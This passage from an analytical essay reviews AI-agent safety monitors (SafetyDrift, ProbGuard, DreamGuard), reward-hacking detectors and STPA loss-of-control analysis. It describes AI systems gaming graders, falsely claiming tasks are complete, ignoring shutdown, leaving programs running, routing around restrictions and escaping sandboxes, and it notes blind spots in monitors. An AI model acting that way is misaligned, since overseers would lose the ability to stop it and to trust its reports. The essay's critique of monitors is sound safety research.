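Data exposure and tool power can only rise, because reading a password, for example, cannot be undone. In the formula, reversibility describes only the latest action. This combination loses the order of events. If an agent looks something up online, then reads a sensitive file, then permanently deletes a scratch file, the rules count a violation although no data has left the company.

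To estimate how agents move between levels, Dhodapkar and Pishori had Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, attempt 40 office and technical tasks in a simulated environment, most of them about nine times. This produced 357 traces, or records of runs. From 285 of them they counted 2,375 moves from one step to the next:

| Level now | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
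|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This works like the transition table for the overheating tank, except that the monitor takes the current level as known, so it needs no filtering. If **P** is the table, the probability of a violation within h steps, starting from level i, is

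P(violation within h steps | level i) = [**P**ʰ]ᵢ,Violated

which means multiplying the table by itself until it covers h steps, then reading off the entry in row i and the last column. For an agent at Mild and two steps, there are three ways to get there. It can violate at once, stay at Mild and then violate, or move to Elevated and then violate:

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 = 0.235

Over five steps, the printed figures give a probability of about 45%, and the paper's unrounded figures give 46.3%. The five-step probability from Critical is only 29.5%, so the supposedly worse level looks safer. This happens because the table combines different kinds of tasks. Mild states occur mostly in communication and research tasks, which all ended in violations, while Critical states occur in every kind of task.

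Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate table for each of four task categories. In research and communication tasks, the probability of a violation within five steps is 85.1% for an agent at the Mild level and 96.9% for one at Elevated. In data handling, it is between 56% and 67% at every level. In system administration and code debugging, it is always below 5%.

When the agent proposes an action, the monitor works out the resulting level, looks up the probability for that category and raises an alarm if the probability exceeds a threshold. Thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5 worked best. The lookup takes less than a microsecond, but about 15% of actions fit none of the classification rules and need a much slower call to a language model.

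On the remaining 72 traces, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each action separately detected 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of safe runs. Showing it the three most recent actions increased detection to 57.9% and false alarms to 47.1%.

### Why every agent in the model eventually violates

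The SafetyDrift table is an absorbing Markov chain. The next level depends only on the present one, and Violated, like the tank's runaway reaction, is an absorbing state. Standard theory gives the probability of ending up there. Let **Q** be the part of the table covering moves among the other four levels, and **R** the column of moves into Violated. Then

**N** = (**I** − **Q**)⁻¹ and **B** = **N** × **R**

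where **I** is the identity matrix. Each entry of **N** is the average number of steps an agent spends at one level if it starts from another. **B** lists the probability of eventually reaching Violated from each level, and all four entries are exactly 1.

Dhodapkar and Pishori write that "every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised", and they attribute this to the model's one-way design. Levels never fall, and every level has some chance of leading to a higher one. The model has no state for a finished task, so a run can end only in a violation, and a 7% chance per step becomes a certainty over unlimited steps.

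Real runs end, and 171 of the 357 traces ended without a violation. According to the printed table, an agent that starts at Safe takes about 14 steps on average to reach a violation, but the average run lasted 8.3 steps. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge in their discussion that agents complete their tasks, and that the relevant probability is that of a violation within a task's expected length.

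A second absorbing state, "finished", would fix the model. Suppose that at each step an agent at Critical has a 7% chance of a violation and a 20% chance of finishing. The probability that it ever violates is then 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.20), or 26%.

### What the task category alone would catch

The counts of violations by category suggest a much simpler monitor.

| Category | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|
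| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

Flagging every communication and data-handling task before it begins, without watching the agent, would catch 180 of the 186 violations and raise false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs.

The 72 test traces contain 38 violations and 34 safe runs, in about the same proportions by category. About 20 of the violations should be in communication tasks, 16 in data handling and two in technical work. The simple rule would therefore catch about 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%), with four false alarms in the 34 safe runs (11.8%), matching the monitor's headline figures to one decimal place.

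Dhodapkar and Pishori do not test or discuss this rule. They compare their monitor with a keyword filter and two language-model judges, none of which uses the task category. They also tried a more elaborate chain that accounts for the previous level, and its detection and false-alarm rates were identical. They conclude that the extra memory has no practical benefit, but one would also expect identical rates if the task category almost entirely determines the monitor's output.

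The monitor could still help with timing. It raises an alarm at Mild, typically three or four steps before the violation, whereas a flag on the whole task doesn't show when to step in. This is useful for communication tasks but less clearly so for data handling, where the five-step risk is above 50% even at Safe, so a threshold of 0.4 to 0.5 would set off the alarm at the first step.

Two features of the experiment make even the timing uncertain. Dhodapkar and Pishori split the traces by category and outcome rather than by task, so repeats of the same task probably appear in both training and test data. If so, the results show how well the monitor handles familiar tasks. The classifier also cannot read what an agent sends, so an agent that removes customers' names before emailing a report still counts as a violator. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate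 for communication tasks.

### ProbGuard: a chain learned from rehearsals

*PROBGUARD* (Wang and Wei, 2025) builds the state from yes-or-no questions that a designer chooses for each kind of work. For a household robot, the questions might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away longer than some limit. Each possible set of answers is a state, and "stove on, robot away, limit passed" is the unsafe one.

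The program then runs the agent many times and counts its moves between states. In one example, 31 of the 184 moves out of "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, which gives that move a probability of 16.85%.

Rare moves are a problem for this method, since a move that never happened in the sample would get a probability of zero. ProbGuard can add 1 to the count of every move that the designer considers possible:

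P(i → j) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of observed moves from state i to state j, nᵢ is the total number of observed moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of possible successors of i. If a state has three possible successors and one of them never occurred in 30 observed moves, that successor gets a probability of 1/33, or 3%.

During a task, the monitor uses the agent's current state to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe. It intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter.

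The method comes with a sampling guarantee. Given enough runs, the estimated probability will be within ε of the true one with a confidence of at least 1 − δ. Wang and Wei use ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. For a single probability estimated from independent runs, a standard formula gives the number required:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(40) / 0.02 ≈ 185

This matches the bottom of their range for driving, which is 185 to 1,016 runs. For household tasks, where they consider a stronger guarantee, the range is 530 to about 100,000 runs.

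The experiments used 30 runs per scenario or task, for which the same formula guarantees an error of no more than 25 percentage points. That is too loose to tell a 70% chance of staying safe from a 50% chance. Wang and Wei acknowledge that 30 is below the requirement and say they wanted to see whether the monitor was useful anyway. They also note that the guarantee does not cover a poor choice of questions. If the answers leave out something that affects the agent's behaviour, more runs will not help.

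They first tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system made of neural networks and hand-written rules, with no language model. The seven test scenarios involved collisions and traffic violations.

| θ | Warning before the violation in each scenario, in seconds, shortest first | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01, 0.34, 0.77, 6.22, 12.57, 13.41, 15.84 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01, 0.77, 1.76, 9.33, 13.41, 15.84, 23.02 | 75% |
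| 0.7 | 0.77, 13.41, 15.15, 15.84, 21.06, 23.87, 38.66 | 100% |

According to the abstract, warnings came up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold with no false alarms. That figure is from the best of the seven scenarios, and in three of the others the warning came less than a second ahead. The abstract also gives a figure of up to 38.66 seconds at stricter thresholds, but at the setting that produced it, the alarm sounded on every safe drive.

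The second test used simulated household tasks and an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. When the monitor estimated a low probability of staying safe, it could stop the agent or add a warning to the agent's prompt that named the safety rule, the current state and the risky move.

| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop at θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
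| Stop at θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop at θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn at θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings reduced unsafe runs by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent at θ = 0.3 allowed about as many completed tasks but twice as many unsafe runs. The advantage of warnings over stopping is probably ProbGuard's most useful result, because a warned agent can turn off the stove and carry on, which a stopped agent can't do. However, about 38% of the warned runs were safe but did not complete the task.

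The monitor also needs data from earlier runs of the same task. Wang and Wei learned a separate chain for each household task from 30 runs of that task. This is reasonable for a robot that makes the same dinner every evening. An office agent that gets a new request every few minutes would need a chain that covers many tasks, which the experiment did not test. The learned rates can also go out of date when the agent changes.

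### Learning the state instead of choosing it

In SafetyDrift and ProbGuard, people choose what the monitor tracks, whereas *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to choose. The network keeps a running summary of the task as a fixed-length list of numbers. When the agent proposes an action, the network predicts how the action would change the summary and produces two scores, one for whether the action itself would cause harm and one for whether the run is heading towards harm.

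To train the second score, the team labels the harmful step 1 and gives the three steps before it a target value of

e^(−(d − 1)/1.5)

where d is the number of steps until the harm. The targets are 1 for the step just before the harm, 0.51 for the one before that and 0.26 for the third. All earlier steps get 0. At runtime, DreamGuard averages this score over recent steps, so that one odd reading matters less than a steady rise, and combines it with the first score.

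The team sets the alarm threshold by recording the highest combined score in each of a set of safe runs, then choosing a value that only a chosen share of safe runs, α, would exceed. With 99 safe runs and an α of 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. About 5% of new safe runs should then set off the alarm, provided they resemble the old ones.

Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard on SafetyDrift's traces. On held-out traces from the same source, it caught 96.3% of unsafe runs, raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones, and gave an average of 3.63 steps' warning. With the same thresholds, its false alarm rate rose to 9.8%, 13.6% and 29.4% on three other collections of agent tasks.

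The SafetyDrift result improves on the original monitor's 11.8%, but on very few runs. Its percentages are consistent with one miss in 27 unsafe runs and one false alarm in 27 safe runs. Flagging tasks by category alone would produce about three false alarms in 27 safe runs, if the mix of tasks is the same as in the full data. A difference of two runs is too small to show that the learned summary adds much to the category label. The timing comparison with rival systems is also doubtful, because most of the rivals' percentages are consistent with 31 unsafe runs rather than 27.

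DreamGuard's live test is more informative. Lin and colleagues attached it to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and ran 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases. Of the unsafe cases, 9 ended safely without a guardrail and 35 with DreamGuard. The agent completed 47 of the harmless tasks with DreamGuard, compared with 49 without a guardrail. With TS-Guard, the next-best guardrail, 32 unsafe cases ended safely and the agent again completed 47 harmless tasks.

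For this test the team set α at 0.6, which would allow false alarms on 60% of safe runs like those used for calibration. The monitor disrupted harmless tasks far less than that, so a false-alarm rate chosen on one kind of work doesn't reliably predict the rate on another, which may be higher or lower.

### Readings from inside the model

Other monitors measure a model's internal activity as it works. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. They trained versions of the language model Qwen on different mixtures of honest and cheating examples, and built a detector for the internal activity that distinguishes a cheating version from an honest one. They then placed the versions in a text-based household game with added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader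 or claiming that an unfinished task was complete.

A higher reading from the detector did not always mean more cheating. The version trained only on cheating examples had an average reading of 0.966 but cheated in about 1% of its steps. A version trained on an even mixture had a lower reading, 0.894, but cheated in about 22.5%. (The paper also gives 45% for the mixed version, apparently because it counts the same actions under two headings. The lower rates fit its total of 184 cheating steps.) Wilhelm and Kao conclude that the activity indicates a tendency and the situation helps determine whether the model acts on it.

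They then tried to predict whether the next action would be cheating. Of 7,322 steps, 184 came just before a cheating action. Using only the detector, they flagged the 20% of steps with the highest predicted risk and caught 68% of the 184. About 125 of the 1,464 flags were correct, or one in 12.

As with SafetyDrift, a simple label (here, which version took the step) does about as well as the detector. The version trained on the even mixture took 8% of the steps but did nearly three quarters of the cheating. Flagging all of its steps would have caught more cheating than the detector did, with fewer than half as many flags.

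The detector alone was only slightly better than chance at predicting a broader class of bad moves, which includes invalid and counterproductive actions. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next word and facts about the situation, such as the previous action, improved the predictions considerably. Of the 20% of steps rated riskiest with these additions, about 81% led to a bad move, compared with 53% of all steps. Internal readings therefore seem more useful as one input to a risk model than as an alarm on their own.

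### Most alarms would be false

More than half of the runs in SafetyDrift's test set were violations, so an alarm was right about nine times in ten. A company would hardly deploy an agent that leaked data in every second task. Suppose that one run in 1,000 violates, and that the monitor keeps its published rates. In 100,000 runs:

- 100 runs violate, and the monitor catches about 95 of them;
- 99,900 runs are safe, and the monitor raises a false alarm on about 11,800.

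Only 95 of roughly 11,900 alarms are true, or 0.8%. The calculation is the same as for the overheating tank's alarm.

| Share of runs that violate | True alarms at SafetyDrift's rates | True alarms at DreamGuard's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 89% | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.5% | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 0.26% |

If one run in 1,000 contains a violation and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alarm, finding one real violation takes about 21 hours at SafetyDrift's detection and false-alarm rates. That might be worthwhile for a leak of medical records, but not for a badly formatted report.

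The 0.8% may well be optimistic, since SafetyDrift's false-alarm rate was low partly because the test contained no safe communication tasks. If only one run in 1,000 contains a violation, nearly all communication tasks must be safe, and the monitor would raise an alarm on any of them that reached Mild. In an office where half the work is communication, the false-alarm rate could approach 50%, and about one alarm in 500 would be true. Refitting the tables to the office's own runs would lower the estimated risk, but the company would need to collect enough violations first.

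Longer runs also make false alarms more likely. The traces in SafetyDrift average 8.3 steps. If a monitor has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, a run of that length has less than a 1% chance of at least one false alarm. Over 1,000 steps, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

If one run in 1,000 contains a violation, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1% for half of the alarms to be true. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 safe runs without a false alarm. SafetyDrift's test set had 34 safe runs. ProbGuard's false-alarm rate of 0% at its lowest threshold is similarly uncertain, since even 100 safe drives without an alarm would be consistent with a true rate of 3%.

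A weak alarm can still be useful as the first stage of a search for violations. SafetyDrift's alarm takes almost no compute, and when it fires, the probability of a violation rises from 0.1% to 0.8%. If a slower second check with the same error rates also flagged the case, the probability would rise to about 6%, provided its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's. A human reviewer would then have far fewer cases to read.

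### Warning time and response time

Whether 3.7 steps is a long warning depends on how long a step takes and who has to respond. At ten seconds per step, 3.7 steps last 37 seconds. Software can respond in that time, but a person who first has to read the record probably cannot.

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking, which examines their tool use and reasoning and sends suspicious cases to people. It reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of completion. A 30-minute response would fit into 3.7 steps only if each step lasted about eight minutes. A review after the run can limit the damage and help engineers correct the agent, but it can't prevent the first leak. A faster version could eventually check actions before the agent takes them.

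ProbGuard's driving results show the same problem over a shorter time. A car braking hard from 50 kilometres an hour needs about two seconds to stop, so a warning 0.34 seconds before a collision is too late. The shortest warning time, 0.01 seconds, is less than the 0.1 seconds the monitor takes to calculate the probability.

Office agents have an advantage over cars and chemical reactors here, because software can often hold an action until a check is complete. DreamGuard runs before each action and takes about 25 milliseconds per check. In one of its test cases, an agent has to replace a vulnerable piece of software without breaking the system that depends on it. DreamGuard lets the agent inspect the files and raises the alarm only at the harmful step. This gives no early warning, but the alarm still comes in time because the agent has not yet carried out the step.

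Early warning matters more when stopping is dangerous or expensive. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and a car cannot safely stop in the middle of traffic. In such cases, the monitor has to raise the alarm while it is still possible to stop safely.

However, earlier alarms are based on less evidence. *JANUS* (2026) measured this by giving a guard called VANGUARD only the first part of each run, and averaged the results over three collections of test tasks.

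| Share of the run available to the guard | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 25% | 28.0% |
| 50% | 17.5% |
| 75% | 12.1% |
| 100% | 7.2% |

When the monitor had only the first quarter of the run, nearly four times as many attacks succeeded as when it had the whole run. Early detection was especially hard on the LPS-Bench collection, because risks in an agent's plans often became clear only from later context.

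Developers are now extending this kind of monitoring to much longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) says the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its earlier tests had not captured. The company added monitoring of whole runs, among other changes, before restoring limited access.

An operator can match the response to the strength of the evidence. A warning in the agent's prompt does little harm if the alarm is false, so it suits an early, uncertain estimate. Holding an email for human approval is more disruptive, but makes sense just before an irreversible action.

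## When the failure is not in the model

A risk model can give a probability only to failures that somebody has put in it, so it assumes that the failure modes are known. In a Bayesian network, the probabilities of a variable's states must add up to 1, so all the probability is spread over the listed states, and new evidence only moves it from one state to another. When an unlisted failure occurs, the evidence raises the probability of whichever listed failure fits it best, even if none fits well.

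Suppose the pressure in a tank is rising and the network lists two causes, a cooling failure (prior 0.9) and a blocked vent (prior 0.1). The thermometer shows a steady temperature, and a flow meter shows that the vent is clear. A cooling failure would produce these readings only if the thermometer were faulty, which has a probability of 0.001. A blocked vent would produce them only if the flow meter were faulty, with a probability of 0.0005. Then

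P(cooling failure | readings) = 0.9 × 0.001 / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.0005) = 0.95

The real cause, which nobody listed, is a contaminant that reacts to produce gas but little heat. The operators see a 95% probability of a cooling failure and start repairing a cooling system that works.

The low denominator in Bayes' rule is a sign that the actual failure may not be in the model. It equals 0.00095, so according to the model's tables, fewer than one pressure rise in 1,000 should come with these readings. The final probabilities don't show this number, so the program has to record it separately. An alert on unusually low values would catch some unlisted failures, but not one that resembles a listed failure. With dozens of instruments, almost any exact combination of readings is improbable, so engineers would also have to know what values are normal.

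### Buncefield's missing scenario

Chemical plants commonly build their lists of possible failures with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team works through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if flow, temperature or pressure departed from the design, using prompts such as "no flow". The list therefore depends on what the team knows.

On the night of 10–11 December 2005, a storage tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, overflowed and released more than 250,000 litres of petrol. The vapour ignited in a massive explosion, and the fire burned for five days. More than 40 people were injured, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin's anniversary issue, *Buncefield* (2025), and hundreds could have been killed or injured if it had happened on a weekday.

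Overfilling a tank is a familiar failure, but the depot's assessment left out the possibility of an explosion. Its worst case was a petrol fire in a pool on the ground. An event tree without an explosion branch can have the right frequency for the overflow and still badly understate the harm, because it assigns all the probability to milder outcomes.

According to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* (2007), no hazard assessment of the depot would have anticipated so severe an explosion. The board had at first accepted the common view among British experts that the event was unprecedented, but similar incidents abroad soon came to light. Paltrinieri, Øien and colleagues note in *Atypical Accident Scenarios* (2013) that vapour clouds had exploded at oil depots about once every five years since the mid-1960s. If the world had 10,000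 such depots, that would be one explosion per depot in 50,000 years, too rare for any site to have learned of the danger from its own records.

Trees along the edge of the site probably made the flame accelerate, because branches and twigs stir up turbulence. Ivan Vince, a safety consultant, points out in a letter to the Loss Prevention Bulletin that a journal had already published a model of this effect in 2004. The paper's title was a question about whether tree belts increase the risk of explosion, but nobody at a 2007 meeting of explosion specialists recalled having seen the paper.

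### Searching for what others already know

Paltrinieri and colleagues call such cases "unknown knowns": the knowledge exists, but not among the people drawing up the list. Their remedy is the Dynamic Procedure for Atypical Scenarios Identification (DyPASI), which Paltrinieri, Tugnoli and colleagues (2013), in *DyPASI Methodology*, set out in five steps:

1. Draw an ordinary bow-tie.
2. Search accident databases and the research literature for events involving the same substance, equipment or kind of site.
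3. Rank the results by relevance and severity, from near miss to disaster.
4. Turn the important ones into chains of cause and consequence, and add them to the bow-tie.
5. Mark the barriers that worked or failed in those events, and propose new ones.

The search returned 79 records for petrol tanks at an oil depot. Fires and spills were the most common, but the ten vapour cloud explosions ranked first because of their severity. The new event tree includes the explosion and how petrol breaks into droplets as it cascades from an overfilled tank, which helps the vapour spread.

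The test had the benefit of hindsight, since the team knew which accident the search had to find. Some of the evidence also dated from after Buncefield. However, seven of the nine similar explosions the paper lists happened between 1962 and 1999, so an analyst who ran the search in 2004 would have found plenty of evidence. The test does not show how many irrelevant scenarios a plant would also have to examine.

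Paltrinieri and colleagues describe DyPASI as mainly reactive. For accidents without precedent, they propose monitoring the organisation, with indicators such as how often staff review the safety report and what fraction of past accidents they consider in each review. These indicators may show that a list of accident scenarios is probably poor, but not what is missing.

### Accidents in which every part works

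Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes a more fundamental objection in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). She argues that fault trees, bow-ties, HAZOP and standard PRA all rest on an incomplete idea of causation, in which accidents come from parts that fail or from deviations that lead to failures. Computer control and growing complexity have made other causes more important, including design errors, flawed software requirements and unsafe interactions between parts that all work as intended.

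An explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, in 2014 illustrates the argument. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst pellets inside, because earlier tests had shown this. The composition of the pellets had since changed, but nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene reacted with the pellets and formed gas. When liquid then rose too high in a neighbouring vessel, an automatic system worked as designed and closed the line to the flare to keep the liquid out. This trapped the gas, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it.

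No safety device failed. The protection system worked on demand and helped to destroy the reactor. An ordinary event tree would put "protection system works" on the safe branch, so a low probability of failure on demand (PFD) would make the plant look safer.

Leveson says much the same about software, which rarely breaks but may do exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. Slides from PSAS (2024), the MIT partnership that promotes Leveson's methods, go further and claim that PRA has never been shown to work and "almost surely does not".

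### What defenders of PRA answer

The fullest defence of PRA here is much older than Leveson's paper. In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003), Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer also at MIT, concedes that PRA handles software failures, design errors and wrong actions by operators during an accident poorly or not at all, and that it leaves out safety culture. But he argues that PRA still finds scenarios that older methods missed. The first large reactor study, in 1975, identified an important path by which radioactivity could bypass the containment building. Engineers had used a traditional method to identify 106 critical failure scenarios for the space shuttle's auxiliary power units. A PRA then found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of them were not among the 106.

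Apostolakis also argues that critics misunderstand how people use the numbers. Decisions are "risk-informed, not risk-based", meaning the estimate is one input alongside traditional requirements such as safety margins and layers of protection. An incomplete list of possible failures does less damage when those requirements are in place, because they may protect against failures that nobody foresaw.

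Another reply, *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (Hopkins, 2023), argues that Leveson misdescribes the "Swiss cheese" model, which pictures barriers as slices with holes and an accident as a path through all of them. Leveson treats it as a chain in which each failure causes the next. Hopkins answers that the model assumes no such chain and attributes the holes to management decisions, sometimes made years earlier. This corrects a distorted account of barriers, but it doesn't make the probabilities attached to them any more reliable.

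Defenders of risk assessment often distinguish well-made assessments from poor or misused ones. Alexander, of the University of York, objects that this distinction is useful only if there are robust ways to find the flaws in a particular assessment.

Leveson's strongest point is about what the traditional methods prompt people to look for. A fault tree can include "catalyst reacts with ethylbenzene", but an analyst has to think of adding it. Khakzad Rostami's model of the Bellwood fire even included a design flaw, the undersized ventilation hood, but gave it far too low a probability. A design flaw is either present in a plant or not, and failure rates from other plants are a poor guide to whether it is.

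### Looking for unsafe control actions

Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a management team, issues commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller acts on a process model, which is its picture of the process and may be wrong or out of date. At Moerdijk, the operators thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat, because nothing showed them how fast the temperature was rising.

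Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent that works inside an AI company. They reconstructed a generic company from public documents and followed the method's four steps:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The team listed six losses, including loss of control over the company's own code and infrastructure, and eight hazardous conditions that could lead to them. One is that the agent acts faster than its overseers can detect and intervene.
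2. **Control structure.** Three controllers appear in the diagram: the safety and security staff, the software engineer and the agent itself. The agent is both a controller, since it changes the code, and a process that people control.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow from not giving it, from giving it, from giving it at the wrong time, or from stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. Seven commands produced 22 unsafe actions.
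4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst works round the control loop and looks for reasons why each unsafe action might happen, or why a correct command might have no effect.

The command to shut down an agent shows what the fourth step can find.

| Place in the control loop | How the shutdown could fail |
|---|---|
| The decision | Staff see the danger, but company procedure delays the order |
| The feedback | The alert waits in a queue |
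| The command's route | The shutdown needs the agent's cooperation, and the agent does not respond |
| The agent's response | The agent stops, but programs it started keep running |

A bow-tie would probably show the off-switch as a single barrier with one PFD. STPA splits its failure into separate problems that engineers can fix, several of which involve no broken component.

A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, which the team checked. A second copy of the model then grouped them into about 30 general types (the published table has 35). Carlucci and colleagues describe these as candidates, not a complete list, and expect that other analysts using the same documents would produce a different set.

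The best evidence that STPA finds more than HAZOP comes from a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant, which Leveson summarises. The plant's HAZOP team had produced 436 recommended actions but missed a flaw in the automation that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire found the flaw with less than half as many people and in less than half the time. The result is impressive, but the comparison favoured STPA because it centred on an incident that the HAZOP team had already missed, so HAZOP could not have done better. A fair trial would also include incidents that HAZOP teams had anticipated, and would count how many of STPA's warnings were useless.

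### A list without probabilities

STPA does not estimate the likelihood of its scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues decline even to rank theirs, because figures based on public documents would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". They set aside fault trees, event trees and bow-ties because these methods trace accidents to failed parts and need a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They rejected probability estimates because no catastrophic loss of control has happened from which to calculate a rate. Another group, working at about the same time and with the same lack of data, put the probability of such an event at 12.8% in the June 2026 bow-tie.

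STPA instead produces requirements, by restating a hazard as a rule that the system must obey to prevent it. For example, the overseers must be able to detect and stop a dangerous action before the agent can complete it. If they cannot, the company must slow the agent down or hold its output. Like the fixed limits in aviation and nuclear power, such a rule doesn't depend on a probability.

The rules do not help a company decide which of 35 problems to fix first. Some of the scenarios above can be given numbers. For example, a company can measure from its logs how often an alert reaches a person only after the harmful step, and put that frequency in a Bayesian network. According to PSAS, analysts cannot simply attach numbers to STPA scenarios, because there are no probabilities for design errors and software. That is too sweeping for scenarios like the late alert, but a company has no comparable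 count for a flaw that nobody has found yet.

### Why an agent's list is harder to close

Traditional hazard analysis has worked best where engineers can trace failures to broken parts and where systems "do not learn, adapt, or develop new capabilities", according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). AI agents can do all three, and their failures are hard to trace to a broken part.

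A valve can open, close or stick partway, and an analyst can list what follows from each. An AI agent's tools are more general. With 20 tools, an agent can follow 20⁸, or about 26 billion, different sequences over eight steps, not counting the inputs to each tool. A command line alone lets it write and run new programs. The SafetyDrift monitor reduces all this to 60 combinations. If an agent leaked a secret by a route that the monitor's rules treat as harmless, the monitor would place the run in one of those 60, possibly a safe one.

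An AI agent's tasks are also not fixed in advance. A refinery unit processes much the same materials every day, and its designers know what they are. A general office agent may handle payroll in the morning and a legal dispute in the afternoon, and the harm it can do depends on the task.

When an AI agent gains new abilities, the list of possible failures grows even if no one changes the equipment. A bug in the software that confines a model may hardly matter if the model cannot find security holes, but a later version that can find them can use the same bug to escape. One of the general scenarios from Carlucci and colleagues is an agent that meets a restriction and finds another way to finish the job. A blocked pipe does not search for another route, so a plant's list does not need to include every gap that a search could find.

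STPA is only a partial answer. Barrett and colleagues wrote prompts to help analysts think of causes specific to AI, but considered a simple system with one control loop. They leave multi-agent systems and AI systems that modify their own training to future work.

### Adding an "other" state

We could add a state to the network for everything not on the list, as Kaplan and Garrick did with the "other" row in their table, but its probability would be hard to update. To apply Bayes' rule, we need the state's prior probability and the probability of the observed readings if the state is true. We can't work out the second without knowing what an unknown failure would look like.

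In the example of the tank with rising pressure, suppose "other" has a prior of 0.01 and the two listed causes share the remaining 0.99. If unknown failures produce the observed readings with probability 0.001, the same as a cooling failure, the probability of "other" stays at about 1%.

A more neutral choice is to treat every combination of readings as equally likely under "other". The thermometer shows "steady" or "rising" and the flow meter "clear" or "blocked", so there are four combinations with a probability of 0.25 each. The probability of "other" then becomes

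0.01 × 0.25 / (0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.00095) = 0.73

Now suppose the engineers divide "rising" and "blocked" into four degrees each. There are then 25 combinations, each with a probability of 0.04. The same calculation gives 30%, even though the tank and the observed readings haven't changed.

A catch-all state is therefore more useful as a trigger for human review than as a measurement. When its probability jumps, the model's other explanations fit the evidence badly, and the operator should pause the work and have a person investigate. The state can't show which barrier to repair or what will happen next, because an unknown failure has no event tree. Leaving it out isn't neutral either, because that sets its prior probability to zero, which no evidence can raise. Murray and colleagues did this in their cyberattack models.

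### Estimating how much is missing

The prior for "other" need not be a guess if there is a log of past incidents. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once:

P(next incident is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

The chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about N₁/N, where N is the number of incidents recorded and N₁ is the number of kinds seen only once. If a company has recorded 40 incidents with its agents, and 12 are of kinds that occur only once in the log, that chance is about 12/40, or 30%.

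This is because 12 of the 40 incidents in the log are each the only one of their kind, so any of them would have been a surprise if it had come last. This reasoning holds only if incidents keep coming from the same source and each kind stays as likely as before.

Raising the prior in the tank example from 0.01 to 0.30 makes the result much less sensitive to how the engineers divide up the readings. The probability of "other" becomes 99% with four combinations and 95% with 25. But it is still only 31% if unknown failures produce such readings with probability 0.001.

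With only forty incidents, if five kinds have occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation puts the 95% range for the chance that the next incident is of a new kind at roughly 9% to 51%. Even 9% would be a problem for a model that assumes the chance is zero.

The definition of a "kind" matters more. The estimate is 100% if the safety team treats every incident as its own kind, and zero if it merges the 12 single cases into six pairs. The reduction of 250 loss scenarios to 35 types shows how much freedom the people sorting them have. The team should fix the sorting rules before counting, and two incidents should count as the same kind only if the same barrier would stop both.

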